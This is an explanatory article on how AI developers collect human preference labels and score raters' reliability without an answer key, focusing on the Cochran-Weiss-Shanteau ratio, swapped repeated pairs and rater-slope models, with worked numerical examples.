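# Selecting and weighting human raters for AI preference labelling by discrimination and consistency

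## How preference labels are collected and why raters are scored

Developers train AI language models partly on judgements by human raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers) about which of two answers is better. Some raters judge better than others because they read more carefully, know the subject or apply the instructions more consistently. Rater scoring means estimating that difference numerically, so that developers can decide whose judgements to collect and how much to trust them. This is difficult because many of the questions have no agreed right answer against which to check the raters' work.

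Developers use the judgements late in training. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, after which it tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which completed a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name and then continued with governors, senators and calendar trivia. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the standard remedies. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which response people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly.

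AI systems now do some preference labelling, but developers still pay people to do it. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection" among the jobs Anthropic gives to outside workers, according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' policies.

### How a label is made

A preference label starts with a prompt and two responses. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert uses the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B says only that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater reads both and picks A. The pair of responses is the item, and the recorded choice is the label.

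Most developers ask raters for more than which of two responses is better. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale, used for early Claude models, that had no midpoint, so raters had to favour one response. Raters can also score each response separately, say from 1 to 5, and the developer then compares the scores to infer the preference. In practice, almost all developers train on comparisons and reduce the graded answer to which response won.

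Few companies publish their methods in any detail, but the chip maker NVIDIA is an exception. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of just over 40,000 items, judged by more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters judged each item independently. They used a six-step scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better), with no zero, and justified each rating in a sentence or two. They could also declare neither response valid, and one such vote removed the item.

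NVIDIA then kept the three labels closest to each other, dropped the item if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average. Suppose four raters give 2, 2, 1 and −3. The −3 is dropped and the rest average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the item enters the training set as "Response 2 is better". The dissenter may have been careless, or may have been the only one to notice a mistake in Response 2. The procedure can't distinguish these cases, which is roughly the problem that rater scores are supposed to solve.

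The format of the question also affects the label. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computing course judge 720 items by scoring each response separately and, at another time, choosing between the responses. Raters agreed with one another about equally well in both formats. But a rater's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own scores only 60 percent of the time. The figure rises to 88 percent if a tie counts as compatible with either choice, so ties explain much of the mismatch, though probably not all of it. A score given to a rater based on one format may therefore not apply to the other.

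### From labels to a trained model

To turn choices into numbers, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a score *s*, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, σ(2 − 1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50 wins in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". One important simplification is that the formula has no term for the rater, so it treats a careful specialist's choice and a random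 click as draws from the same probability.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score per response. Training adjusts it to reduce the loss −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), averaged over all labels. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the loss is about 0.31 for a label that favours A and 1.31 for a label that favours B. The label for B also pushes the scores harder, so at this point it takes almost three labels for A to offset it. This is appropriate if the label for B reflects a real preference, but a problem if the rater was not paying attention. The developer then tunes the language model towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data.

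Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed how to skip the separate reward model. DPO uses the same labelled pairs to adjust the language model itself, making the chosen response more probable and the rejected response less probable. It still uses the Bradley-Terry model, but scores a response by how much more probable it has become than it was under a fixed copy of the starting model. The adjustment is largest on pairs that the language model currently ranks the wrong way round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and steadier training.

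*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same preference pairs can be used to train a reward model or in DPO. Neither method protects the developer from bad labels, and the paper cites several studies that put the noise in preference data above 20 percent.

### Why there is often no answer key

Some items have a correct answer. If one response solves an equation and the other gets it wrong, a program can produce the label without a rater. Developers use preferences when a program can't do this. Lambert shows two models' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Wang and colleagues use the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot nobody can verify. People disagree even about plain informational answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds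 too verbose, and that a cautious answer may suit safety-critical work but annoy people in casual conversation.

An odd-looking label is thus not necessarily a mistake, but raters do make mistakes. Liu and colleagues list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the causes, and expect unmonitored raters to save effort by answering at random. Their simple model describes a rater by one number, the probability that the rater treats an item carefully. A careful answer is a draw from the preferences of the whole population, and a careless one is a coin flip. If the population splits evenly on an item, a careful answer is also statistically a coin flip, so inspecting the label cannot show whether the rater was careful.

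Hiring an expert to check raters' work is of limited help because the expert has to inspect so many labels. On three of the four public datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, the expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 of a rater's labels to separate careful raters from careless ones with reasonable accuracy. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows the true split of opinion on every item. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, the company might as well pay the expert to do the labelling, and the expert's labels would then need checking too. Judging raters by the finished model's performance is no better, because developers pool labels from many raters, often together with labels from AI systems, and cannot trace a strength or weakness back to one person.

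Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000 and reports that buyers discard much of the first batches. A score that identified weak raters early could save some of that money.

### Stability and validity

Showing a rater the same item twice tests their consistency without an answer key. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, ten raters repeated their judgements after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same option both times in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" labels were less consistent, and the researchers then tested models only on items first labelled "much better".

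The 68 percent measures stability, which is whether a rater gives the same answer when a comparison is repeated. Validity is whether the answer measures what the developer wanted to measure. A rater who always picks the longer response will have perfect repeat agreement (the share of repeated comparisons in which a rater chooses the same response both times), but their labels will be nearly worthless as a measure of helpfulness.

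*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case, in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both have real preferences and may report them very consistently, but they are judging different things, and at least one of them is not answering the question the developer had in mind. Repeating items will not reveal this. The paper instead recommends methods such as statistically comparing how different groups respond to the same items, or finding out how raters interpret the instructions.

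Low stability is informative, but it has more than one cause. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many survey respondents gave close to random answers when interviewers asked them the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that people reply to be cooperative but have no opinion. An unstable answer can also come from a weak preference. A rater who chooses A three times in four will give the same answer on two independent occasions only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50 percent for someone who answers at random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be defensible. By the usual statistical standards, it would take more than a hundred repeated items to distinguish this rater from a random one using repeat agreement alone, which is more than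 all ten raters in the memory study completed in total.

### What a developer can do with a rater score

The crudest use of a rater's score is to decide whether to admit or dismiss the rater. NVIDIA screened raters by credentials instead, asking for a relevant degree for science items, work experience for code and fluency for other languages. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that OpenAI applied a soft cut-off at 75 percent agreement with its own researchers when it selected raters for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model.

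Weighting keeps all raters in the pool but varies their influence, though a weight of zero has the same effect as dismissing a rater. The developer multiplies each label's contribution to training by the rater's weight, or counts weighted votes when several raters judge the same item. If three raters with a weight of 0.5 choose A and two raters with a weight of 1 choose B, B wins by 2 to 1.5, although most of the raters preferred A.

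A developer can also route each item to the raters most likely to judge it well. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, employed 29 professional raters and assigned prompts to them by subject, according to each rater's expertise and past performance.

These uses place different requirements on a score. A score used to dismiss raters only has to be accurate near the cut-off, whereas weighting requires the size of the gap between two raters' scores to be meaningful. Routing requires a separate score for each subject, which takes many more labels per rater. Once a rater is dismissed, the developer gets no further labels from them and has little chance of discovering that the decision was wrong.

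Irving and Askell proposed testing human judges before most of this data was collected. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (February 2019) called for experiments on human judgement, with a view to a scheme in which two AI systems debate a question and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The outcome depends on the quality of the judge, so Irving and Askell asked whether researchers could tell good judges from bad. They suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts or of people with more time to think. Ideally they wanted a filter that needed no independent source of truth, though they acknowledged that researchers would need such a source to find out whether the filter worked. They also warned that a filter might bias the choice of judges, and asked whether skill in one domain would carry over to another.

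The answers depend on what the raters are for. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the developer's judgement to new cases, raters who supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and raters who have some authority to settle the matter because they represent the public. A rater who is excellent in one role can be unsuitable in another.

There are three views of rater scoring. The first is to score raters by their own answers. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio does this by dividing how much a rater's answers differ between items by how much they vary when the same item is repeated. The second is to score raters by their agreement with other raters or with known answers. The third treats differences between raters as part of what the developer set out to measure, so filtering raters by score changes the result.

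## The first view: score raters by discrimination and consistency

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed the CWS ratio in 2003 to measure expertise when nobody can check the expert's answers. They had doctors, auditors and personnel managers in mind.

### A judge as a measuring instrument

Where an agreed right answer (a gold standard) exists, it is easy to find the expert by picking whoever comes closest to it. Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues (2002) point out in *Performance-based assessment of expertise* that such standards are rare in the fields where experts work, and "that's why experts are needed in the first place". Courts, for example, need a magistrate's judgement partly because no table gives the right sentence for every offence. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, give film reviews and teachers' grades as other examples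 of judgements that nobody can mark as right or wrong.

Some researchers conclude that expertise in such fields can't be measured. Weiss and colleagues cite the psychologist Anders Ericsson for the view that measuring performance makes sense only once people have agreed on a gold standard. Employers instead rely on substitutes such as years of experience, which Weiss and colleagues consider risky. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler identify reputation and confidence as other common substitutes. NVIDIA's degree requirements for raters are also substitutes, since they describe the person rather than the person's work.

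Weiss and Shanteau instead treated a judge like a measuring instrument. You can test a thermometer by using it twice in each of several tubs of water at different temperatures, even if you don't know what those temperatures are. A thermometer that shows 20 degrees in every tub is stuck, and one that shows 20 and then 35 in the same tub a moment later is erratic. The test would miss a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high, because detecting that fault requires a known temperature.

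Weiss and Shanteau believed that this kind of evaluation underlies almost all skilled work. They sorted expert tasks into judgement, prediction, teaching and physical performance, and argued that the last three require something in addition to judgement. A forecaster must also anticipate change, a teacher must also motivate, and a violinist needs trained hands. These extra requirements can make it hard to tell how good the underlying judgement is. Preference labelling has few of them, so it should suit the ratio better than many of the jobs the ratio was designed for.

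### From measurement scales to people

The "C" in CWS stands for the statistician William Cochran, who in 1943 was comparing measurement methods, not people. Schoeman and Schumann (1969), in *Comparison of the sensitivities of similar independent and non-independent experiments*, report his suggestion that researchers choose between two scales by considering both how large a difference each reveals between experimental treatments and how large its errors are. A sensitive scale shows the differences clearly and has little random error.

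Suppose a bakery is deciding whether tasters should score loaves from four recipes out of 5 or out of 100. The scores out of 100 will differ more between recipes, but they will also vary more when a taster tries the same loaf again. Comparing only the differences between recipes would favour the 100-point scale because its numbers are bigger. Dividing the variation between recipes by the variation within each recipe cancels the units, so the bakery can compare the two scales. Weiss and Shanteau's ratio has the same form, but it evaluates a person instead of a scale.

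Statisticians also developed tests for whether one such ratio is really larger than another. Schumann and Bradley (1957), in *The Comparison of the Sensitivities of Similar Experiments*, derived a test for independent experiments. Schoeman and Schumann extended the theory to methods applied to the same material, where the results are correlated. The correlated case is closer to that of a developer who gives two raters the same items, because items that happen to be easy to tell apart will raise both raters' ratios.

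### Calculating the ratio

A developer needs each rater to give several items numerical scores at least twice. Suppose two raters score four responses from 0 to 100, then score them again a few days later.

| Response | Rater A's scores | A's average | Rater B's scores | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 24 | 22 | 45, 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 40, 36 | 38 | 50, 40 | 45 |
| 3 | 60, 64 | 62 | 60, 50 | 55 |
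| 4 | 80, 76 | 78 | 55, 65 | 60 |
| All | | 50 | | 52.5 |

With *n* items and *r* scores for each, the calculation is:

Discrimination = r × Σ(item average − overall average)² / (n − 1)

Inconsistency = Σ(score − item average)² / (n × (r − 1))

CWS ratio = discrimination / inconsistency

Statisticians call the numerator the mean square between items and the denominator the mean square between replications, where a replication is a repeated judgement of the same item.

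Rater A's item averages lie 28 below, 12 below, 12 above and 28 above the overall average of 50. Squaring these differences stops the positive and negative ones from cancelling out, and the squares add to 1,856. Multiplying by 2, because each item has two scores, gives 3,712. Dividing by 3 gives a discrimination of 1,237.3. The divisor is 3 rather than 4 because the four differences sum to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth.

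The inconsistency comes from the differences within each pair of scores. A's two scores for the first response are each 2 points from their average of 22, so they contribute 2² + 2² = 8. The other three responses contribute 8 each, for a total of 32. The two scores in a pair are always equally far from their average, so each pair supplies only one independent piece of information. Dividing 32 by the four pairs gives an inconsistency of 8. Rater A's CWS ratio is 1,237.3 / 8, or about 155.

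Rater B's item averages range only from 45 to 60, and the two scores for each response are 10 points apart. The same steps give a discrimination of 83.3, an inconsistency of 50 and a ratio of about 1.7.

### Why chance level is about 1

If a rater never reads the responses and makes up every score, their item averages will still differ a little by chance. The average of two random scores has half the variance (a measure of spread based on squared distances) of a single score, and multiplying by *r* in the top half of the ratio corrects for this. The top half therefore estimates the variance of the rater's random scores, as does the bottom half, so the ratio tends to be around 1.

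This calculation is the F-ratio from analysis of variance, a standard test of whether several averages differ by more than chance, so any statistics program can compute it. By the same theory, if random scores follow a bell curve, about 31 random raters in 100 would match or beat B's 1.7 on four items scored twice, and fewer than 1 in 5,000 would match A's ratio. B puts response 4 first, as A does, and may have some sense of quality, but four items are too few to tell. One experiment by Weiss and colleagues used 64 items, each judged twice. With that many, only about 2 random raters in 100 would reach 1.7.

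For a rater who can tell the items apart, the ratio also grows with the number of repetitions, *r*. Its expected value is roughly 1 plus *r* times the real spread of the rater's item averages divided by the rater's random variance. If A scored each response five times instead of twice, with no change in skill, the ratio would rise from 155 to about 385. Developers can therefore compare ratios only between raters who have taken the same test. Weiss and colleagues also require that every candidate face essentially the same conditions.

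### Why the ratio needs both parts

A rater who gives every response 50 is perfectly consistent, but their scores contain no information about quality. The calculation then gives 0/0, which is undefined. A developer's software should treat that result as a failure rather than as missing data, because a consistency check alone would pass this rater.

Discrimination alone has the opposite weakness, because it can reward erratic scoring. Suppose Rater C scores the four responses (0, 80), (90, 30), (20, 60) and (100, 60). C's discrimination is 733, almost nine times B's, because these erratic scores produce widely spread averages. But C's inconsistency is 1,650, so the ratio is only 0.44. Weiss and Shanteau stressed that a judge can easily improve one property by sacrificing the other. A rater who suspects that items will be repeated can stay consistent by scoring near the middle, and a rater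 who wants to look decisive can use the extremes. They argued that a judge must evaluate the items accurately to do well on both.

That argument doesn't fully hold for coarse scales. Suppose a rater gives 50 to three responses and 51 to the fourth, then repeats the same scores later. The inconsistency is zero and the discrimination is slightly above zero, so the ratio is infinite. Exact repetition is unlikely on a 100-point scale but much more common on a five-point scale. A developer needs enough items that even good raters will give some of them a different score the second time.

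Raters who remember their earlier answers create a similar problem because they can repeat a score without judging the response again. Weiss and colleagues presented their 64 items in a new random order each time, which makes individual answers harder to remember. They acknowledge that some tasks can be done meaningfully only once, and that using the ratio requires assuming that judgements made at different times are comparable. That assumption can fail when a careful rater notices a factual error on the second reading and lowers the score. The new score is more accurate, but the calculation counts the change as inconsistency.

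### What the size of the ratio means

When a rater's inconsistency is small, tiny changes in it change the ratio a lot. If A's two scores for each response were 2 points apart instead of 4, with much the same averages, A's ratio would rise from 155 to 641, though few developers would care about the difference. So a ratio of 155 does not mean that A is about 90 times as good as B.

The ratio is safer for ranking raters than for weighting their labels directly. Herowati et al. (2017) use it to rank experts and describe the idea as "the ability to differentiate consistently". A developer who wants to weight labels has to convert the ratio into a sensible weight first, because multiplying A's labels by 155 and B's by 1.7 would leave B's labels with almost no influence.

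Ranking raters by this ratio also doesn't show which responses each rater can tell apart. Saylor Academy's *More on ANOVA* explains that an analysis of variance tests only whether all the averages are equal, not which ones differ. Suppose Rater D gives three responses about 78 and the fourth about 22, again with 4 points between the two scores for each response. D has noticed one terrible response but can't separate the other three. D's ratio is 196, which is higher than A's, although A separated all four. D may be the better choice if the developer mainly wants to catch terrible responses, but A is much more useful for training a model to distinguish good responses from slightly better ones.

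The ratio also does not depend on how harsh a rater is. If A gave every response 20 points less, the ratio would stay the same because the distances from the averages would not change. Halving every score would not change it either, because the numerator and denominator would both shrink by a factor of four. This is an advantage when developers infer preferences by comparing one rater's scores for two responses, since a harsh rater is equally harsh to both. It is a problem when they compare a response scored by a harsh rater with a response scored by a generous rater.

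### Why a high ratio is not enough

Weiss and Shanteau described a high ratio as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. A rater who tracks quality gives different scores to responses of different quality and similar scores to the same response each time, so their ratio will be high as long as the responses differ in quality. But a rater can also get a high ratio by consistently scoring something other than quality.

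Rater A, for example, could be scoring by length. Suppose the four responses are 110, 190, 310 and 390 words long, and A gives one point for every five words, plus or minus 2 points. This produces exactly the scores in the table and the same ratio of 155. If the longest response is mostly padding and the shortest is correct and complete, A's labels will reliably teach a model to pad its answers. A rater who misread the instructions and gave high scores to bad responses could also get 155, since reversing the order of the scores changes neither half of the ratio.

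Larrick and Feiler illustrate the general point with an astrologer, who can reason consistently about the stars and human behaviour although the predictions have no connection with reality. Weiss and colleagues accept that a judge who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can score well on the index. They answer that the researcher must choose a measure that reflects what is central to the task, which takes knowledge of the field. In their studies of simulated air traffic control, they eventually settled on the time that aircraft took to pass through a sector. Researchers can therefore use the ratio without knowing the answer to each item, but they still need to know what a good answer would depend on.

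A developer can test directly whether irrelevant features affect raters' scores. Shanteau and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of personnel selection and found that irrelevant attributes of the candidates were more informative about expertise than relevant ones. Similarly, a developer could show raters a concise version and a padded version of the same answer. A rater who consistently scores the padded version higher is discriminating on length.

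Early evidence that the ratio detects skill came largely from comparing groups that researchers already believed to differ in expertise. Shanteau and colleagues reported that it correctly distinguished groups of auditors and revealed differences between agricultural judges with different specialisms. But Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, found no significant difference between the ratios of qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students. Weiss and colleagues admit that comparing groups in this way is circular, since it assumes that the researcher can already identify the experts, but consider this unavoidable at first. Tests against known correct answers are more convincing.

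The ratio may still be useful where errors are too rare to separate good performers. Two air traffic controllers who have avoided collisions all week have identical safety records, but one may handle similar situations much more consistently than the other. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) found that the ratio was more sensitive than error counts to improvement with practice in simulated air traffic control.

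### Why Weiss and Shanteau distrust consensus

The more popular way to score judges without an answer key is to compare them with each other. Weiss and Shanteau object that people may agree on poor answers. Weiss and colleagues suggest this could happen in mental arithmetic, where many people might round the numbers before multiplying them. If all but one person rounds both numbers to 30 when multiplying 33 by 34, they will answer 900, and the one who gives the right answer, 1,122, will get the lowest score for disagreeing with the others.

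The same thing can happen with preference labels. Suppose four raters score purely by length and give four responses 20, 40, 60 and 80. A fifth rater reads the responses carefully, finds that the longer ones are worse, and gives them 80, 60, 40 and 20. The group averages are 32, 44, 56 and 68. On every response, the careful rater is four times as far from the group average as the others are, so a score based on consensus ranks the only useful rater last. If all five are equally consistent when they rate the same responses again, their CWS ratios are the same.

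A tie is better than ranking the careful rater last, but the developer still can't tell which of the five to trust. The ratio doesn't penalise a consistent rater for disagreeing with the others, but raters who share a bias can still score well on both discrimination and consistency. There is also a good argument for consensus, because independent people aiming at the same correct answer tend to be right on average. Consensus did well in Weiss and colleagues' own experiments on arithmetic and golf putting. Their objection to it applies most strongly where raters share a shortcut or a misconception, and a developer without an answer key often won't know whether they do.

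### Other ways to measure the two parts

Weiss and Shanteau deliberately left open how to measure discrimination and inconsistency. They saw the trade-off between the two as the core idea, and mean squares are one convenient way to express that trade-off when the answers are numbers.

Squaring gives large slips a great deal of influence. Suppose Rater A mistypes the last score in the table and enters 40 instead of 76. The CWS ratio falls from 155 to 3.5. Weiss and colleagues note that an index could use absolute distances instead. For Rater A, we can divide the average distance of the item averages from the overall average by the average distance of the scores from their item averages. The result is 10 without the slip and 2.4 with it, so the slip still lowers the ratio, but by a much smaller factor. The absolute version also has a different chance level, so a developer can't reuse the benchmark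 of 1.

Both versions require numerical scores, but most preference datasets record only which of two responses the rater chose. A developer can't compute an average or a distance from a choice of A over B, and so needs a different measure of discrimination and inconsistency.

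## How to compute the ratio from pairwise preferences

The CWS ratio needs at least two answers from the same rater about the same item, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets rarely contain such repeats. They found some in PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, an inconsistency that a single score would not have revealed.

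### Repeating pairs with the sides swapped

A developer can mix repeats of some pairs into a rater's work, with the left and right responses swapped, because some raters favour one side. A rater who always clicks the left response will have 100 percent repeat agreement if the layout stays the same, but 0 percent if the sides are swapped, because they will pick a different response the second time. A rater who clicks at random will average 50 percent either way.

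Group averages can hide these habits. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time when the order was random, while the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 percent of the time. But a person who always clicks left and a person who always clicks right would also average 50 percent. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, reports that individual raters chose option A between 52.8 and 70.0 percent of the time. The rater at 70 percent may have had a habit, or option A may often have been better. Repeating pairs in swapped order would help to separate these explanations.

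When a rater changes their preference after the two responses swap sides, they have clicked the same side twice. If a rater does this on 12 pairs, six times on the left and six on the right, they were probably unsure. If 11 of the 12 were on the left, the rater probably tends to choose the left when a pair is close. That rater may still be useful, since showing half the pairs in each order stops the habit from favouring either response overall.

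### Spacing the repeats

The repeats also need to be far enough apart that raters don't answer from memory. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* treats a second judgement as a fresh sample of the evidence only if the person has forgotten the first decision or doesn't know the case is the same.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is a good example of the design, although its eight raters judged how similar two responses were rather than which was better. Each rater saw three pairs again, with the sides reversed and at least 12 other items in between. They repeated their exact rating on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never moved by more than one point. However, 12 items took only about nine minutes at the raters' average pace, so some raters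 may have remembered their answers. The three-day gap in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* makes this less likely, but a long gap requires raters to come back, and their opinions may change in the meantime.

It also helps not to tell raters about the repeated items. *Expertise-based ranking of experts* (Herowati, Ciptomulyono and colleagues, 2017) describes a medical study in which physicians estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 patients, five of whom appeared twice without the physicians' knowledge.

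### Calculating a ratio from choices

If raters judge each pair more than once, a developer can use the CWS calculation from the previous section almost unchanged. The developer randomly labels one response in each pair X and the other Y, then records a choice of X as 1 and a choice of Y as 0. Suppose a rater judges 20 pairs twice, choosing X both times for eight pairs, choosing Y both times for another eight, and switching for the other four. The 16 consistent pairs have averages of 1 or 0, and the other four have averages of 0.5. This gives a discrimination of 0.42, an inconsistency of 0.10 and a ratio of 4.2.

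When the rater chooses X and Y about equally often, the ratio is very close to the number of pairs on which they repeated their choice divided by the number on which they switched, here 16 / 4 = 4. Repeat agreement of 50 percent, which is chance level, gives a ratio of about 1, and 90 percent gives about 9. The 68 percent repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to a ratio of 2.1, or 2.8 for preferences first marked "much better" and 1.4 for those first marked "slightly better".

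If the developer swaps the responses' sides when repeating a pair and requires a choice, repeat agreement already includes discrimination. A rater who can't tell the responses apart can't consistently choose the same one, unless they remember it or use an irrelevant feature such as length.

Ties complicate this, because a rater who declares every pair a tie is perfectly consistent. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) provides a useful way to count the outcomes, although its judges were language models. For each swapped pair, the judge can choose the same response twice (C), choose opposite responses (B), declare a tie only once (U) or declare a tie twice (T). The paper's measure of overall consistency, (C + T) / N, where N is the number of pairs, gives full marks to the judge who always declares a tie. The CWS calculation doesn't. If we record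 a tie as 0.5, it becomes approximately:

CWS ratio ≈ (C + U/4) / (B + U/4)

A rater with 12 pairs in C, two in B, four in U and two in T gets a ratio of 13 / 3, or about 4.3. The rater who always declares a tie gets 0 / 0, which a developer should again treat as a failure. But because the formula doesn't include T, a rater who declares 18 ties and chooses consistently on the other two pairs gets an infinite ratio. The developer therefore also needs to check C / N, the share of pairs on which the rater consistently picked a winner.

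Allowing ties is reasonable, since some responses are equally good and a forced choice between them is random. But in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual raters declared ties on anywhere from 0 to 25.7 percent of pairs, and raters who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

### The rater slope

Counting agreements treats easy and close pairs alike, even though a rater will look more consistent on pairs where one response is obviously better. If the developer has an estimate of each response's quality, they can instead measure how strongly the rater's choices depend on the difference in estimated quality between the two responses.

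Let Δs = s_A − s_B be the difference in quality between responses A and B, and suppose the rater perceives it as a × Δs + ε. The rater's discrimination, *a*, is how much the perceived difference changes when the real difference changes. The noise, ε, varies randomly from one occasion to the next. We assume it follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, and the rater's inconsistency, *b*, sets its spread.

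The rater chooses A when the impression is above zero, which happens when ε is greater than −a × Δs. For logistic noise, the probability of this is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((a/b) × Δs)

The rater slope is discrimination (*a*) divided by inconsistency (*b*). If *a* is 10 and *b* is 5, the slope is 2, and the rater chooses the better response 88 percent of the time when the gap is 1. If *a* is 20 and *b* is 10, the rater's choices follow the same pattern, so the developer can learn the ratio but not the two numbers separately. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 20, the slope is 0.5, and the rater chooses the better response 62 percent of the time at the same gap. The standard Bradley-Terry formula gives every rater a slope of 1.

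The slope and the CWS ratio measure similar things on different scales, because the CWS ratio uses variances, which are squared. Logistic noise has a variance of π²b²/3. If the rater reported each impression as a number on two occasions, the expected CWS ratio would be roughly:

CWS ratio ≈ 1 + (6/π²) × (a/b)² × V

where V is the variance of the quality gaps among the pairs. With V at 1, slopes of 1, 2 and 4 give CWS ratios of about 1.6, 3.4 and 10.7. Doubling the slope quadruples the part of the ratio above 1. A developer who used CWS ratios as weights would thus exaggerate the differences between good raters compared with one who used slopes.

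A slope has no meaning without a quality scale, because multiplying every quality score by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that the choices determine the slopes only up to a common factor, provided that the compared items differ in quality. If all the items were equally good, every judge would choose at random and we could not estimate the slopes. Xu and colleagues fix the scale by setting the average quality score to 0 and the average logarithm of the slopes to 0. A slope of 2 then means twice the typical slope in that pool, so it may not be comparable with a slope of 2 from another pool.

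Xu and colleagues' method estimates slopes and quality scores together, without repeated pairs or known answers. But the quality scores come from the judges' combined choices, so a careful judge who disagrees with the rest can get a low slope. They warn that the slope measures discrimination relative to the estimated ranking, not objective correctness. The ratio from repeated pairs doesn't have this problem because it uses only the rater's own answers.

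Their application was also easier than preference labelling. The judges were language models, and each quality score belonged to a whole AI system that appeared in many comparisons. In a typical preference dataset, a response appears in one pair and a handful of raters see it, so there is little evidence for estimating its quality.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a rater by a probability *q* instead of a slope. The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability *q* and otherwise chooses at random. A rater with a slope of 0.5 and a rater with a *q* of 0.53 both choose the better response about 62 percent of the time when the gap is 1. When the gap is 6, the first is right 95 percent of the time and the second only 76 percent, because random choices are wrong half the time however large the gap is. A developer should therefore include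 some very easy pairs. Mistakes on these suggest carelessness, whereas mistakes only on close pairs suggest limited discrimination.

### How uncertain the ratio is

A ratio from a small test can be far from the rater's true ratio. Suppose a rater scores 20 items twice and gets a CWS ratio of 10. The numerator has 19 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information), one fewer than the number of items, and the denominator has 20, one for each repeated item. If the items are a random sample from a larger pool, and both their quality and the rater's noise are normally distributed, the observed ratio divided by the true ratio follows the F distribution with 19 and 20 degrees of freedom.

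That distribution puts 95 percent of its values between about 0.4 and 2.5. Dividing 10 by these limits gives a range of about 4 to 25 for the true ratio. With 100 items instead of 20, the range would narrow to roughly 6.7 to 15. Statistical software can compute these ranges directly, for example with Wolfram's *FRatioCI* function.

The physicians' test was much shorter. Herowati and colleagues reproduce one physician's answers for the five repeated patients, and those answers give a CWS ratio of 580. The same method gives a range of about 80 to 5,400 for the true ratio. The physician almost certainly did better than chance, but a developer couldn't use five items to rank several good raters.

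Binary choices carry less information than scores. A rater who chooses the same response on 16 of 20 repeated pairs has an observed ratio of about 4, but their long-run repeat agreement could be from 56 to 94 percent, which corresponds to a true ratio between 1.3 and 16. A test of this size can catch a rater who clicks at random, but it will often rank two decent raters in the wrong order.

### What repeats cost

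Each repeat uses paid time that could have produced a label for a new pair. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used 75 of its 1,047 judgements, about 7 percent, for repeats and excluded them from training and evaluation. On a $500,000 contract, the same share would cost about $36,000. A developer can recover some of this cost by training on the repeat answers, but a repeat answer usually adds less than an answer about a new pair.

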